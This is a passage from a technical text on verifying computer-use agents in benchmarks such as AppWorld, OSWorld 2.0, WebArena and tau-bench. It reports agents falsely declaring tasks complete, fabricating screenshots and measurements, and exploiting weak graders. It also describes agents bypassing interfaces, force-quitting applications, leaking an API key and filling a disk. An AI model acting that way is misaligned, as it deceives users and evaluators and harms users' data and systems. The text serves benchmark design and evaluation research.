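Faults can remain because the coding agent may make the same mistake about the application in both the module and its tests. OpenComputer therefore adds a repair loop based on real runs. For each application, a strong computer-use agent attempts about 15 tasks that it should be able to complete, and the system saves each run and its final state. A language model judges from the screenshots, actions and final state whether each condition holds. The verifier tests the same conditions on the same state. Where the two disagree, the system determines whether the verifier was at fault. If so, it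 revises the code or documentation and runs the verifier again on the saved state, up to three times. It is not allowed to change the run, the task or the expected result.

One repair involved the photo program darktable. The agent had to import three images, tag all of them "batch_processed" and give them one, three and five stars. The model judged all ten conditions true, but the verifier failed the four that concerned the tag. It looked for the table of tags in library.db, whereas darktable keeps the tags in data.db. The query therefore produced an error, which the verifier counted as a failure. After the repair, all ten conditions passed. A separate "error" verdict, as in OS-Omni, would have revealed the problem without the model's judgment.

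In an experiment with 450 such runs, the model and the verifier disagreed on 159. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to the verifier and repaired 68 of them, 47 on the first attempt. The researchers also compared the verifiers' verdicts with human judgments of 120 other runs. Agreement was 85.2% before the repairs and 94.1% after, a difference of about eleven runs.

Some conditions could not be expressed reliably in code. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. Alignment and layout cause similar problems. OpenComputer excluded 17 tasks with at least one such condition, whereas OSWorld 2.0 keeps some of these conditions and uses model judges to check them. The number 17 understates how much office and design work is hard to check by program, because OpenComputer's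 system had already filtered out proposed tasks whose results it could not inspect.

### Repairing towards a model's verdict

The repair loop uses the model's verdict as its reference, although the model is less accurate than the finished verifier. On the same 120 runs, the model's verdict matched human judgment on 95, and the verifier's matched on 113. The loop could therefore make a correct verifier worse. Suppose an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The screenshot looks right, so the model passes the run, while the verifier correctly fails it. If the system treated this disagreement as the verifier's error, it might loosen the check until the mistake passed.

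The main protection is the step that decides whether the verifier or the model was wrong when they disagree. The system attributed 76 of the 159 disagreements to the verifier. One of two differing verdicts on the same condition must be wrong, so if these attributions are right, the model erred in the other 83 or so runs. Without this step, the loop would have adjusted the verifier to match those errors.

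The repair count cannot show whether the step works, because the system counts a verifier as repaired once it agrees with the model. The human comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that the repairs corrected many more verdicts than they made wrong. But the increase is a net figure, so some correct verdicts may have become wrong. The loop also cannot find errors that the model and the verifier share, since these produce no disagreement.

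The risk depends on what a repair changes. In the darktable case, the new code read the tags from the right file and still required the same tags on the same images. A repair that relaxes a condition is riskier, and the calibration runs may not reveal the damage because they come from tasks the agent was expected to complete and so contain relatively few near misses. A developer can guard against this by rerunning the verifier on the deliberately wrong states after every repair and rejecting any change that lets one of them pass.

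## Side effects and rule violations that success conditions miss

Four of the supplier errand's five postconditions describe something the user asked for. An agent can satisfy all four and also delete the supplier from the address book or send the email twice. A verifier that tests only those four would pass both runs.

The fifth postcondition, that nothing else has changed, is meant to catch these side effects. Programmers call such a requirement a frame condition, and Abrich (2026) uses the term in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To predict the result of an action, a program needs to know what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the list of unchanged things is nearly endless. STRIPS avoided the problem by assuming that an action changed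 only the facts on its lists. Someone writing a verifier can't assume this about an agent's clicks, because the test is meant to find out what they changed.

### Which other changes are acceptable

Every agent would fail the fifth postcondition if it were taken literally, because ordinary use of a computer changes logs and lists of recent files. Those changes are harmless, but others may not be. For example, reading the supplier's last message marks it as read, and some people leave messages unread as reminders.

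Sets make the requirement exact. Let Δ be all the changes between the starting state and the final state, R the changes the request requires, and A the other changes that are acceptable. A run is correct if

R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ A

where ⊆ means "is part of" and ∪ combines two sets. The left half requires every requested change to have happened. The right half allows nothing beyond the requested and acceptable changes. For the supplier errand, a verifier could test the right half like this:

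```
function unrequested_changes(start, final):
    changes = every record added, deleted or edited
              between start and final
    for each result the errand requires:
        cross off the changes that produce it, once
    cross off log entries, timestamps, recent files
        and read markers
    return changes
```

The fifth postcondition holds if the function returns an empty list. The function crosses off the email to the supplier only once, so an identical second email stays on the list and the run fails.

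### AppWorld's tests on database changes

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, tests for both requested and unrequested changes in simulated versions of everyday applications. *ProST* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test teams of small language models, lists nine applications: Amazon, Spotify, Gmail, the payment service Venmo, the expense-sharing service Splitwise, a to-do list, a notes application, a phone and a file system. The agent works without a screen, writing code that calls the applications' programming interfaces. The average task takes 9.8 calls across 1.8 applications.

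The applications keep their data in databases, so the test software can compare each record before and after the run. Every task has hand-written unit tests that check the differences. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. According to Abrich, the tests check which database tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request, and whether the new requests match the shares owed.

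The test on tables is AppWorld's main protection against what Trivedi and colleagues call collateral damage. If the agent deletes a contact during the dinner task, the run fails even if every payment request is correct, because a table changed that should have stayed the same. A separate set of 1,780 unit tests checks the simulated applications themselves, so an unexpected change is less likely to come from a bug in the simulator.

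AppWorld has 750 tasks from 250 scenarios, or three variants per scenario. The variants make the same kind of request with different details, such as other diners and other amounts. The benchmark reports two success measures:

- **Task goal completion** is the share of tasks in which every assertion holds.
- **Scenario goal completion** is the share of scenarios in which the agent passes every variant.

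The scenario measure requires an agent to pass every variant, just as strict success requires it to meet every condition of one task. This detects agents that succeed partly by luck. An agent that always asks the first coworker on the list for money might pass one variant but is unlikely to pass all three.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) extends the AppWorld benchmark with tasks that require the agent to consult the user. On the hardest group, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 35.7% of tasks but completed every variant in 21.3% of scenarios. With three variants per scenario, independent results would have put the second figure at about 5%, so the agent's successes mostly fell in the same scenarios.

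The scenario measure doesn't protect against faults in the tests, because the variants of a scenario tend to have the same faults. If the assertions don't check for a side effect in one variant, they probably don't check for it in the other two.

### Complete target states and protected data

Ullrich and colleagues require the complete state in OpenApps to equal the target, which leaves the set A empty, so any additional change fails the run. This requirement is practical partly because the benchmark's 15 basic tasks are simple, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. For the supplier errand, a single target state would have to include the exact wording of the email.

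Even a complete comparison of states covers only what the benchmark records. Ullrich and colleagues want to exclude harms such as an agent giving the user's card details to a third party while booking a flight. A comparison of states would catch this only if the disclosure left a trace in the applications' files.

*STAGE-Claw* tests agents on an ordinary operating system with files, a browser, email, a calendar, reminders and notes. A complete target state would be hard to write for such an environment. The benchmark instead defines success as reaching one of a set of acceptable final states "while preserving relevant existing state". The task's author must then decide which existing data are relevant.

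The definition is stricter than the published figures. *STAGE-Claw* reports an average score out of 100 and the share of its 40 tasks that scored above 60. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 77.1 and scored above 60 on 80% of the tasks. If a task deducted only 20 points for a deleted note, a run that deleted one could still score well above 60.

The table applies four designs to the supplier errand. The verifier with a list of permitted places accepts changes in the calendar, the spreadsheet, the sent mail and the read markers. The verifier with a list of protected data checks that the contacts and all other calendar events are intact. In each row, the agent has also done everything the user asked.

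| Additional change | Requested results only | Complete target state | Permitted places | Protected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's contact is gone | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A new rule forwards all mail to a stranger | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The supplier received the email twice | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| An old message is marked as read | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

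Only the last row should pass. Checking against the complete target state fails every row, including that one. The list of protected data misses the forwarding rule because its author didn't think of mail settings. The list of permitted places catches the rule even though nobody anticipated it, but it misses the second email because sent mail is allowed to change.

Testers are also more likely to notice mistakes in a list of permitted changes than in a list of protected items. If the author forgets to permit a harmless change, correct runs fail, and somebody will probably investigate. Forgetting to protect something valuable lets damaging runs pass, and testers have less reason to look at runs that pass. A list of permitted changes is therefore safer where the environment is small enough to compare in full, provided the list also limits what may change in each permitted place.

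### An audit of two verifiers

Abrich tested whether the verifiers of AppWorld and WorkArena detect unrequested changes. The method adapts mutation testing, in which developers deliberately add faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich started from the benchmarks' reference solutions, which for WorkArena are the human-written scripts. Each edit omitted some work, entered a wrong value or added an unrequested change. The test software then ran each edited solution through the benchmark's normal actions.

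Before the verifier gave its verdict, a separate check of the stored data established what the run had changed. Abrich counted a pass as a false positive only if this check confirmed an unwanted effect. Without it, the audit would have counted passes for harmless repetitions as false positives, such as setting an alarm for 7:00 twice, which still leaves one alarm.

The AppWorld part covered 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The unrequested change was always a repeat of the last action that stored data. The tests rejected 9 of the 48 edited runs and passed 39. In 33 of those 39, the repeat added no new record, so there was no evidence of a wrong result. In the other six, which were all the variants of two templates, the repeat stored a duplicate. The repeat therefore changed the data in only five templates, and the tests caught it in three and missed it in two.

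Adding one assertion per template, on the number of new records, repaired the tests. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had made a different unrequested change, which neither version caught.

The WorkArena part covered 39 tasks, three variants of each of 13 templates. To test for side effects, Abrich filled in an extra field on a form. WorkArena has a check for this, but the evidence it relies on can disappear before the verifier reads it. Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with one edited run and one correct run. Problems with task configuration or hidden and locked fields left 48 pairs unresolved. In the other 36, the verifier ran once after the form was submitted, and it passed both runs every time. These 36 pairs cover 12 fields in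 only two of the templates.

Running the verifier after every field entry helped, but the verifier still passed 8 of 24 edited runs. A repaired version of the verifier that kept the evidence until the final check rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

The same verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with omissions or wrong values. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. Abrich also cites a study by Sun that altered final states in three benchmarks. The benchmarks' evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful states, and the ten they accepted all involved changes outside the task.

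Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code for places where it might fail, so these figures are not error rates for the benchmarks. Abrich also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the head of a company that develops tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect. But the code and evidence are public, and the separate check of the stored data makes the individual failures convincing.

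Agents sometimes repeat an action without anyone planting the mistake, for instance when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. In 249 of AppWorld's published runs from 2024, the agent created a payment request, and in 29 of those it made the same call twice. All 29 runs failed, for various reasons, so none was wrongly passed.

The gaps also matter for training, because developers use these verdicts as rewards. If a verifier accepts a duplicate, the agent gets the same reward as for a correct run, so training neither encourages nor corrects duplicates. Abrich did not train an agent to test whether duplicates become more common.

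### OSWorld 2.0's separate checks

OSWorld 2.0 reports side effects separately from the task score. On some tasks, the test software runs checks from a list of eight. One looks for passwords or keys in files the agent has published, and three others look for excessive disk use, damaged documents and unexpected programs left running. The remaining four concern permissions and security settings, such as whether the agent has given a user extra administrative powers.

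In one run, a user asked the agent to upload a software project to the code-hosting service GitLab. The agent uploaded the project, including a file that contained an API key, a secret code that gives programs access to a service. In an audio-mixing task, the agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

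Most of these checks don't depend on the task, so they can be reused. They also cover harms that a comparison of application data might miss, such as a full disk. But they are a form of protected list, and none of the eight would detect that an agent had deleted an event from the user's calendar.

Separate reporting shows how much of the work an agent completes and how carefully it behaves. But an agent can publish the key and still get full credit for the upload, and the leak won't affect its place on a leaderboard that ranks agents by task score alone. For harms this serious, the test's author could multiply the score by the result of the check, as with the fifth postcondition in the supplier errand.

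### What the final state cannot show

The full disk and the published key were still there at the end of the run, so a check could find them. Some violations leave no such trace. The verdict V(*s*, *m*) does not depend on the trajectory, so two runs that end in the same state with the same answer get the same verdict, even if the agent broke a rule in one of them.

All five postconditions in the supplier errand may be true even if the agent breaks the user's rules or causes side effects. Suppose the user also says, "Don't look in my private mailbox, and ask me before you write to the supplier." The agent finds the supplier's address in the private mailbox and sends a correct email without asking. It also makes the project folder public while it edits the spreadsheet, then restores the original setting, but a stranger could have copied the folder in the meantime.

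Logs are a partial exception, because applications sometimes record who changed a setting and when, and that record is part of the environment state. A verifier that reads the log can detect that the folder was public for ten minutes. This works only if the log exists and the agent can't alter it.

Agents often try unexpected methods when stuck. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs of OSWorld 2.0 tasks by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about 14% of them, the agent read hidden application data, for example through the browser's programming interfaces. In about a third, it bypassed the visible interface by means such as changing system settings or force-quitting applications. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

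Test software can record the conversation to check for required confirmations. Chen and colleagues do this with a language model that plays the user. In one kind of task, the agent must ask for approval before it buys something whose price has risen. The simulated user matches each question from the agent to an entry in a list of questions and answers. The test software can then check both that the agent asked every required question and that the final databases are correct.

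Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the 516 tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% when it received the user's information in advance, so much of the difficulty came from knowing when to ask the user and what to ask.

### Conditions on logged events

Checking the route an agent took generally requires evidence from the run itself. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) collects this evidence with six mock websites, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a railway ticket office, that log every meaningful step. For example, when somebody adds an item to the basket, the page logs the item's identifier and new quantity.

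The benchmark has 152 tasks with 521 conditions, or 3.4 per task. Each condition specifies an event and the values it must contain. To buy a train ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, the agent has to satisfy seven:

1. It selects the departure city.
2. It selects the destination.
3. It selects the date.
4. It selects a train.
5. It selects the economy fare.
6. It adds the ticket to the basket.
7. It pays, and the payment succeeds.

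An agent that chooses the wrong fare satisfies six of these and scores 0. When checking quantities, the verifier normally uses the last relevant event, so an agent that adds two tickets and then a third fails a task that requires two.

The log can also be used to check the agent's own report. One of the 24 combinations of model and agent software declared every task finished but met the conditions on only 59% of them. The best combination, Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus, passed 82.2%.

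WebPageBench's conditions describe only events that must occur, so an agent that bought the right ticket and then a different one could still pass if the author hadn't anticipated the second purchase. The verifier also tests each condition separately and ignores their order. It could confirm that the agent had asked for permission and that it had paid, but not that it had asked first. The log contains enough information for both checks, so these limits come from the current rules rather than from event logging.

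### Subgoals and inspection of the whole run

OSWorld-Pro divides its tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and has a model judge read each run step by step. An agent completes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. The benchmark's creators, Wang, Dong and colleagues, argue that checking the steps an agent takes becomes more important as agents get better at reaching correct results in undesirable ways. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

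Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, but the gap does not measure how many of its OSWorld passes involved a bad route, because the two benchmarks have different tasks. OSWorld-Pro tasks need an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 for OSWorld tasks, and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

Subgoals are useful for showing where an agent got stuck or wasted effort. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Subgoals are less suited to finding side effects. A subgoal counts as complete once any step completes it, so the agent keeps the credit even if it later undoes the work. And because subgoals describe wanted progress, an agent can complete all of them and also delete a contact it should have kept.

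WeaveBench, the benchmark of 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work, looks for misconduct directly. In the judging procedure of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, a model judge inspects the delivered files, screenshots, logs and recorded actions, and can open files or run commands to check a claim. It looks for nine kinds of shortcut, such as a fabricated screenshot or a measurement that the agent typed in without measuring anything. The score is then:

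- 0, if the judge finds strong evidence of a shortcut
- otherwise, the lower of two numbers: the score for the deliverables and the average of eight ratings, which include the authenticity of the evidence and the use of tools

A run's score is the lower of its conduct and results scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. A run passes if it scores at least 0.8.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also rescored the same runs with a judge that saw only the final deliverables. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks under that judge and 33.3% under the full inspection, or about 23 fewer tasks. The drop ranged from 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points across the four GPT models compared. Fabricated images, one of the most common problems, accounted for 17.6% of 1,735 failed runs by three leading models. The instructions forbade such fabrication and allowed agents to report that they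 had skipped an item.

The drop is good evidence that deliverables alone can mislead a judge, but it doesn't show how much a final-state verifier would miss. The restricted judge saw only the files the agent handed in. A verifier that also checked the applications might have found that a chart in a screenshot didn't exist. The full inspection also rates efficiency and tool use, so some runs may have gone from pass to fail without any cheating.

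A model judge can also miss side effects. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a test of such judges that includes 232 runs labelled as having bad side effects. The judge that detected them best did so in only 24.1% of those runs.

### Routes that are unusual but valid

The main objection to checking the steps an agent took is that it penalises valid alternatives. Researchers gave up matching agents' actions to demonstrations for the same reason, and this is also why OSWorld 2.0 scores the final state.

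This objection applies to the three remedies to different degrees. One hotel task in WebPageBench requires events for choosing the city, the dates and the number of guests. An agent that opened the right results page through a direct link might produce none of these events and fail, although the user would see the same hotels. OSWorld-Pro assigns a particular application to each subgoal, which could count against an agent that got the same result with another program.

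WeaveBench goes further and lists doing screen work through the command line as a form of reward hacking. Its tasks are meant to require both interfaces, so the rule makes sense for measuring whether agents can combine them, but it makes less sense as a general standard. In the supplier errand, a user who wants the right date in the spreadsheet has no reason to care whether the agent typed it into the cell or ran a script. Some of the bypasses that Yuan and colleagues counted may be equally harmless, and they accept workarounds consistent with the task in their own analysis of how agents handle difficulties.

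The objection is strong against a verifier that requires a particular sequence of steps. It is much weaker against one that enforces a rule the user has stated, because every route that respects the rule remains open. A test can keep the two questions separate:

*y* = V(*s*, *m*) × W(*t*)

Here *t* is the trajectory, and W is 1 unless the agent broke a stated rule. For the supplier errand with the user's additional instructions, W is 0 if the agent opened the private mailbox or sent the email without prior approval, and 1 for every other sequence of clicks, keystrokes and commands. Like any other requirement, the rule must appear in the instruction or in a policy the agent can read.

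This leaves the final-state check to catch some bad conduct. For example, force-quitting LibreOffice breaks no rule if nobody has forbidden it. But if the user had unsaved work in another document, that work is lost and the fifth postcondition is false.

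## Grading the agent's text answer

At the end of the supplier errand, an agent might report, "Done, I moved the call to Monday at 10:00, corrected the spreadsheet and emailed the supplier." The message is specific, but every part of it could be false. The user asked for changes in three applications, and a grader that looked for "Monday" and "10:00" in the message would pass an agent that had never opened the calendar. More than half of the failed runs in DevicesWorld ended with the agent declaring the task complete, so false reports of success are common.

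Suppose the user had instead asked, "When is the supplier call?" Nothing in the calendar has to change, so the final state can't show whether the agent found the right event. The natural check is text-answer grading, which scores only the agent's returned text by comparing it with a reference answer. If the agent replies, "The call is on Monday at 10:00", a grader can compare that sentence with the reference when the user asked for the time, but the verifier has to read the calendar when the user asked the agent to move the call.

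### WebArena's graders

WebArena's 812 tasks include questions, requests to open a particular page and requests to change something on a site. Zhou and colleagues use three kinds of comparison to grade answers to the questions.

Exact match is the strictest check. In one task, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". The agent passes only if it returns exactly those two words, so "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails even though it names the right person. Exact match therefore suits answers with one standard form, especially if the agent is told to return nothing else.

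When the wording can vary, the grader checks for required phrases. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, and the answer must contain "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". The surrounding words don't matter, so "The number belongs to Sean Miller, whose address is sean@gmail.com" passes.

Phrase matching can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The grader would reject the correct answer "First name: Sean. Surname: Miller. Email: sean@gmail.com" because the full name never appears as one phrase. It would accept "It isn't Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com), so the number must be somebody else's", which is wrong but contains both phrases. An agent could also pass by pasting in the shop's whole customer list, which includes the right name and email address.

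The grader also cannot check which fact belongs to which phrase. Another task asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times between two places, which are 2 hours 58 minutes and 21 minutes. An answer that swapped the two times would still contain both phrases. For tasks like this, Zhou and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. The model can also accept "2:58" for "2h58min". Its prompt asks it to help a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, incorrect or partially correct, and only "correct" scores 1.

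Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%. They also tested GPT-4 on 900 dates and 900 durations in various formats, and it made no mistakes. But they chose the wrong answers in this test at random, and a random date is easier to reject than one that is close to correct.

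*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an incorrect but close answer that a model judge accepted. The task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive but didn't state the total, which is 53. The judge would have had to add the two figures to notice the error.

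The judge also varies between reports. Zhou and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which applies the same graders to a new set of tasks, uses GPT-4o. *Surfer 2* (2025) takes a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Two published WebArena scores may therefore depend on different judges, and an answer that passes in one report could fail in the other.

For tasks that change a site, a program inspects the site itself. In one task, the user wants to ask a forum "whether I need a car in NYC". The program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". An agent that merely claims to have posted the question fails. The text check still only matches a phrase, so it would reject "Do I need a car in New York City?" and accept "I'm selling a car in NYC".

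If the user only wants to see a page, such as a list of code changes awaiting review, the grader compares the address of the agent's final page with the expected one. Some tasks combine several checks, and the agent has to pass them all. *Secure-CUA* (2026) still used these graders, unmodified, on 400 WebArena tasks in October 2026.

### Wrong reference answers and questions without an answer

All three comparisons depend on a correct reference answer. If the reference is wrong, even a perfect judge of equivalent meaning would reject the correct answer. Two annotators answered each of WebArena's questions, and a third settled any disagreement, but errors remained. WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, includes corrections to 39 of them, nearly a quarter. The share may be different among the other 647 tasks.

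Some tasks ask questions that have no answer. For example, WebArena's online shop gives no contact number, so an agent asked to find one should reply "N/A" or something equivalent. Zhou and colleagues' published success rates imply that about 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks are impossible in this way. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would score about 4.4%, close to the 5.05% of the weakest model they tested. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it could declare a task impossible, 28 of its 95 successes were on these tasks, but it also wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible.

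Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge accepted an empty reply in place of "N/A" on these tasks. They estimate that this fault and the phrase grader's acceptance of irrelevant text inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* (2025) keeps WebArena's websites but replaces its graders. It audits all 812 tasks, repairs faulty checks, clarifies ambiguous instructions, and removes phrase matching and the model judge.

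The agent now returns a structured record instead of a sentence, with separate fields for the type of work it did, whether it succeeded and any data it found. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for the new version, gives the example of a user who wants the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns five pairs, such as "Jan" and 12. The evaluator treats the first value in each pair as a month and the second as a number. It converts "Jan" and "January" to the same form, so either is accepted, but it rejects 13 if the correct number is 12. It has similar rules for dates, sums of money, web addresses and map coordinates. An answer that swapped the walking and driving times would now fail, provided the record had a separate field for each.

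The field for the type of work also prevents some wrong passes. Suppose an agent misunderstands a request for data and only opens the page that contains it. The original grader could pass this run because it checked only that the agent had reached the page. The new grader fails it because the agent reports that it navigated to a page when the task was to retrieve data.

A fixed structure can also clarify what the user wants. In one WebArena task, the user asks for "the full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, which describes the changes to the tasks, quotes an answer that gave the street, town, county, state, postcode and country. Another agent could reasonably leave out the county. In the new version, the agent must give each airport's name, state and postcode. This also makes omissions easier to detect. The quoted answer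 listed only the airport at Buffalo, while the new version's example also lists the one at Niagara Falls.

Some questions needed larger changes. "What are the main criticisms of this product?" has many good answers, and a program can't compare them all with a reference. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes replacing it with a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that list exactly, but the agent no longer has to work out what the reviewers disliked.

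For impossible tasks, the agent must choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of "N/A". ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that a naive guess among *M* statuses would be right about one time in *M*, which would be 20% for the five error statuses. If the impossible tasks are unevenly divided among the statuses, an agent could do better by always guessing the most common one.

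### Checking the browser's requests

For tasks that change data, the new evaluator checks the recorded requests from the browser to the website. A check can specify the address, the method (which distinguishes loading a page from submitting a form), the submitted data and the server's response code. If the supplier call were in a web calendar, the check could require a successful submission to the calendar's address with Monday's date and a time of 10:00.

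A new page layout doesn't break the check as long as the requests stay the same, and testers can grade a stored run again without restarting the website. But ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* acknowledges that the record can't show whether specific text appears on a page or what the page's scripts hold in memory.

*WebArena Verified* calls this verifying the "backend state", but the released evaluator infers the state from the requests, and the inferred state can differ from the actual one. For example, an agent might submit the right change and then undo it with another kind of request. The run could then pass with the wrong final state, unless the task's author also checked for the second request.

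The evaluator may also reject a valid route. If an agent creates the Monday event through the calendar's programming interface, the stored event can be identical to one created in the browser, and a check of the final state would accept either. But the request will be different, and by default ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* requires the request's address to match the expected one exactly. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, describe an agent that does use such interfaces. The agent, Baya, writes a program that uses a website's programming interfaces and automates the browser only for what they don't cover.

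In tests on a single agent, *WebArena Verified* reduced false negatives (finished tasks marked as failed) by about 11%. The abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. A relative reduction would leave nearly nine in ten false negatives. The figure also doesn't cover false positives, which the stricter comparisons and the status codes should reduce.

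### A required state and a required reply

Some users want the agent to change something and also answer a question. In one retail task from *τ-bench*, a simulated customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so Davis prefers the option that saves more money, but also wants to know how much each would save.

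The agent passes only if the return of the water bottle is the only change in the database and the agent's replies contain "54.04" and "41.64". The final score is the product of the database score and the reply score, so an agent fails if it returns the bottle but leaves Davis's question unanswered by omitting the figures, or if it gives the figures but wrongly exchanges the chair.

The check on the replies is a phrase match, so it can pass a wrong answer that contains the right phrases. An agent that returned the bottle but swapped the two savings, telling Davis that the exchange would save 54.04 and the return 41.64, would pass. The benchmark's creators also acknowledge that a pass may not prove success, since an agent could process the return without getting the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

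The database check works only if the customer's instructions lead to a single correct outcome. If they don't specify a payment method, for example, two reasonable conversations can leave the database in different states. The creators ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked for such ambiguities in the tasks with low success rates.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) checks the airline tasks for remaining faults. Two language models receive the transcript of a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key. They attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably satisfied the customer and failed because of how the task was specified.

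### An agent that does nothing

Some of τ-bench's airline customers want something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct final database is then identical to the initial one, and some of these tasks require no particular words in the reply. Both scores are therefore 1 before the agent has done anything:

V(*s₀*, empty reply) = 1

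Here *s₀* is the starting state. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stops immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). The GPT-4o agent in the original experiments passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

More capable models have also scored below the idle agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 30% for GPT-5 with medium reasoning and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the same 50 tasks. An agent that acts can score lower than an idle one because it may grant a request it should have refused.

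A score of 54%, or 27 tasks, is also hard to interpret because up to 19 of those tasks could be ones that an idle agent passes. Claude may therefore have completed as few as 8 or as many as 27 of the other 31 tasks.

Repeated trials don't expose the problem. To measure reliability, τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes a task in every one of several attempts. GPT-4o's rate on the retail tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. The idle agent's 6% doesn't fall, because the agent does the same thing every time.

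Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, which is one more airline task and about four more retail tasks than the idle agent passed. In the additional tasks, the data already contained the required phrases. One required phrase is "4", which would appear in almost any long reply.

Running an idle agent before publication would reveal the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. A better database check can't fix these tasks, because the correct final state is the same as the starting state. The verdict has to depend on something else, such as a reply that explains why the ticket can't be changed. An agent that refused every request would still pass, so the benchmark also needs similar customers whose tickets can be changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the idle agent's score next to the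 others, which at least shows readers how much of a score an agent can get by doing nothing.

### Comparing text and state grading

| | Text answer | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One reference answer per question | A resettable environment and code that reads it |
| Coverage | Questions with a known answer, even on websites the testers can't inspect | Changes in applications the testers can read |
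| Guessing | Easy for yes-or-no questions and short numbers | Hard if several exact values must be right, but unnecessary if nothing should change |
| Ambiguity | Wording, format and how much detail to give | Which of several results are acceptable |
| What it lets through | False reports of work and unrequested changes | Wrong or missing information in the reply |

Text grading usually takes less work to build and maintain. Many questions leave the site unchanged, so the testers may not have to reset it after every run, and they can regrade stored answers if they correct a reference answer. State checks can stop working when the software changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. Such changes can also make the reference answers used in text grading out of date.

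Questions are easier to pass by guessing than tasks that require a change, especially when the question is simple. An agent asked whether the supplier call is on Monday has an even chance of being right without opening the calendar. If it had to move the call instead, it would have to guess the right event, date and time, and then make the change. Question writers can reduce guessing by asking for the date and time instead of a yes or no, and by rejecting answers that list several possibilities.

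Text grading and state checks each miss a different part of the result, so neither is more accurate in general. Suppose the user asks when they last bought shampoo. The agent opens the order history, accidentally clicks "Buy again" and then gives the correct date. Text grading would pass the run, although the user will receive shampoo they didn't ask for. A state check would detect the new order but couldn't verify the date.

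### Tasks that need both checks

Grading the text answer is enough if the agent has read-only access. If the agent could change something while looking for the answer, the grader also needs to check the final state.

Requests that the agent should refuse also need both a state check and a text check. The state check confirms that the agent didn't make the forbidden change, and the text check confirms that it told the user so. Requests that the agent can only partly fulfil need both checks too. For instance, if the supplier's address is missing, the user needs to know that the agent didn't send the email.

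Both checks are also necessary when the user asks for a change and leaves a detail to the agent. Suppose the request is to "move the call to any free hour on Monday and tell me which one you chose." The verifier has to confirm that the hour was free and that the time in the reply matches the time in the calendar. The second requirement is a linking condition, like the one for the calendar and the email.

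## Wrong verdicts and the comparison with model judges

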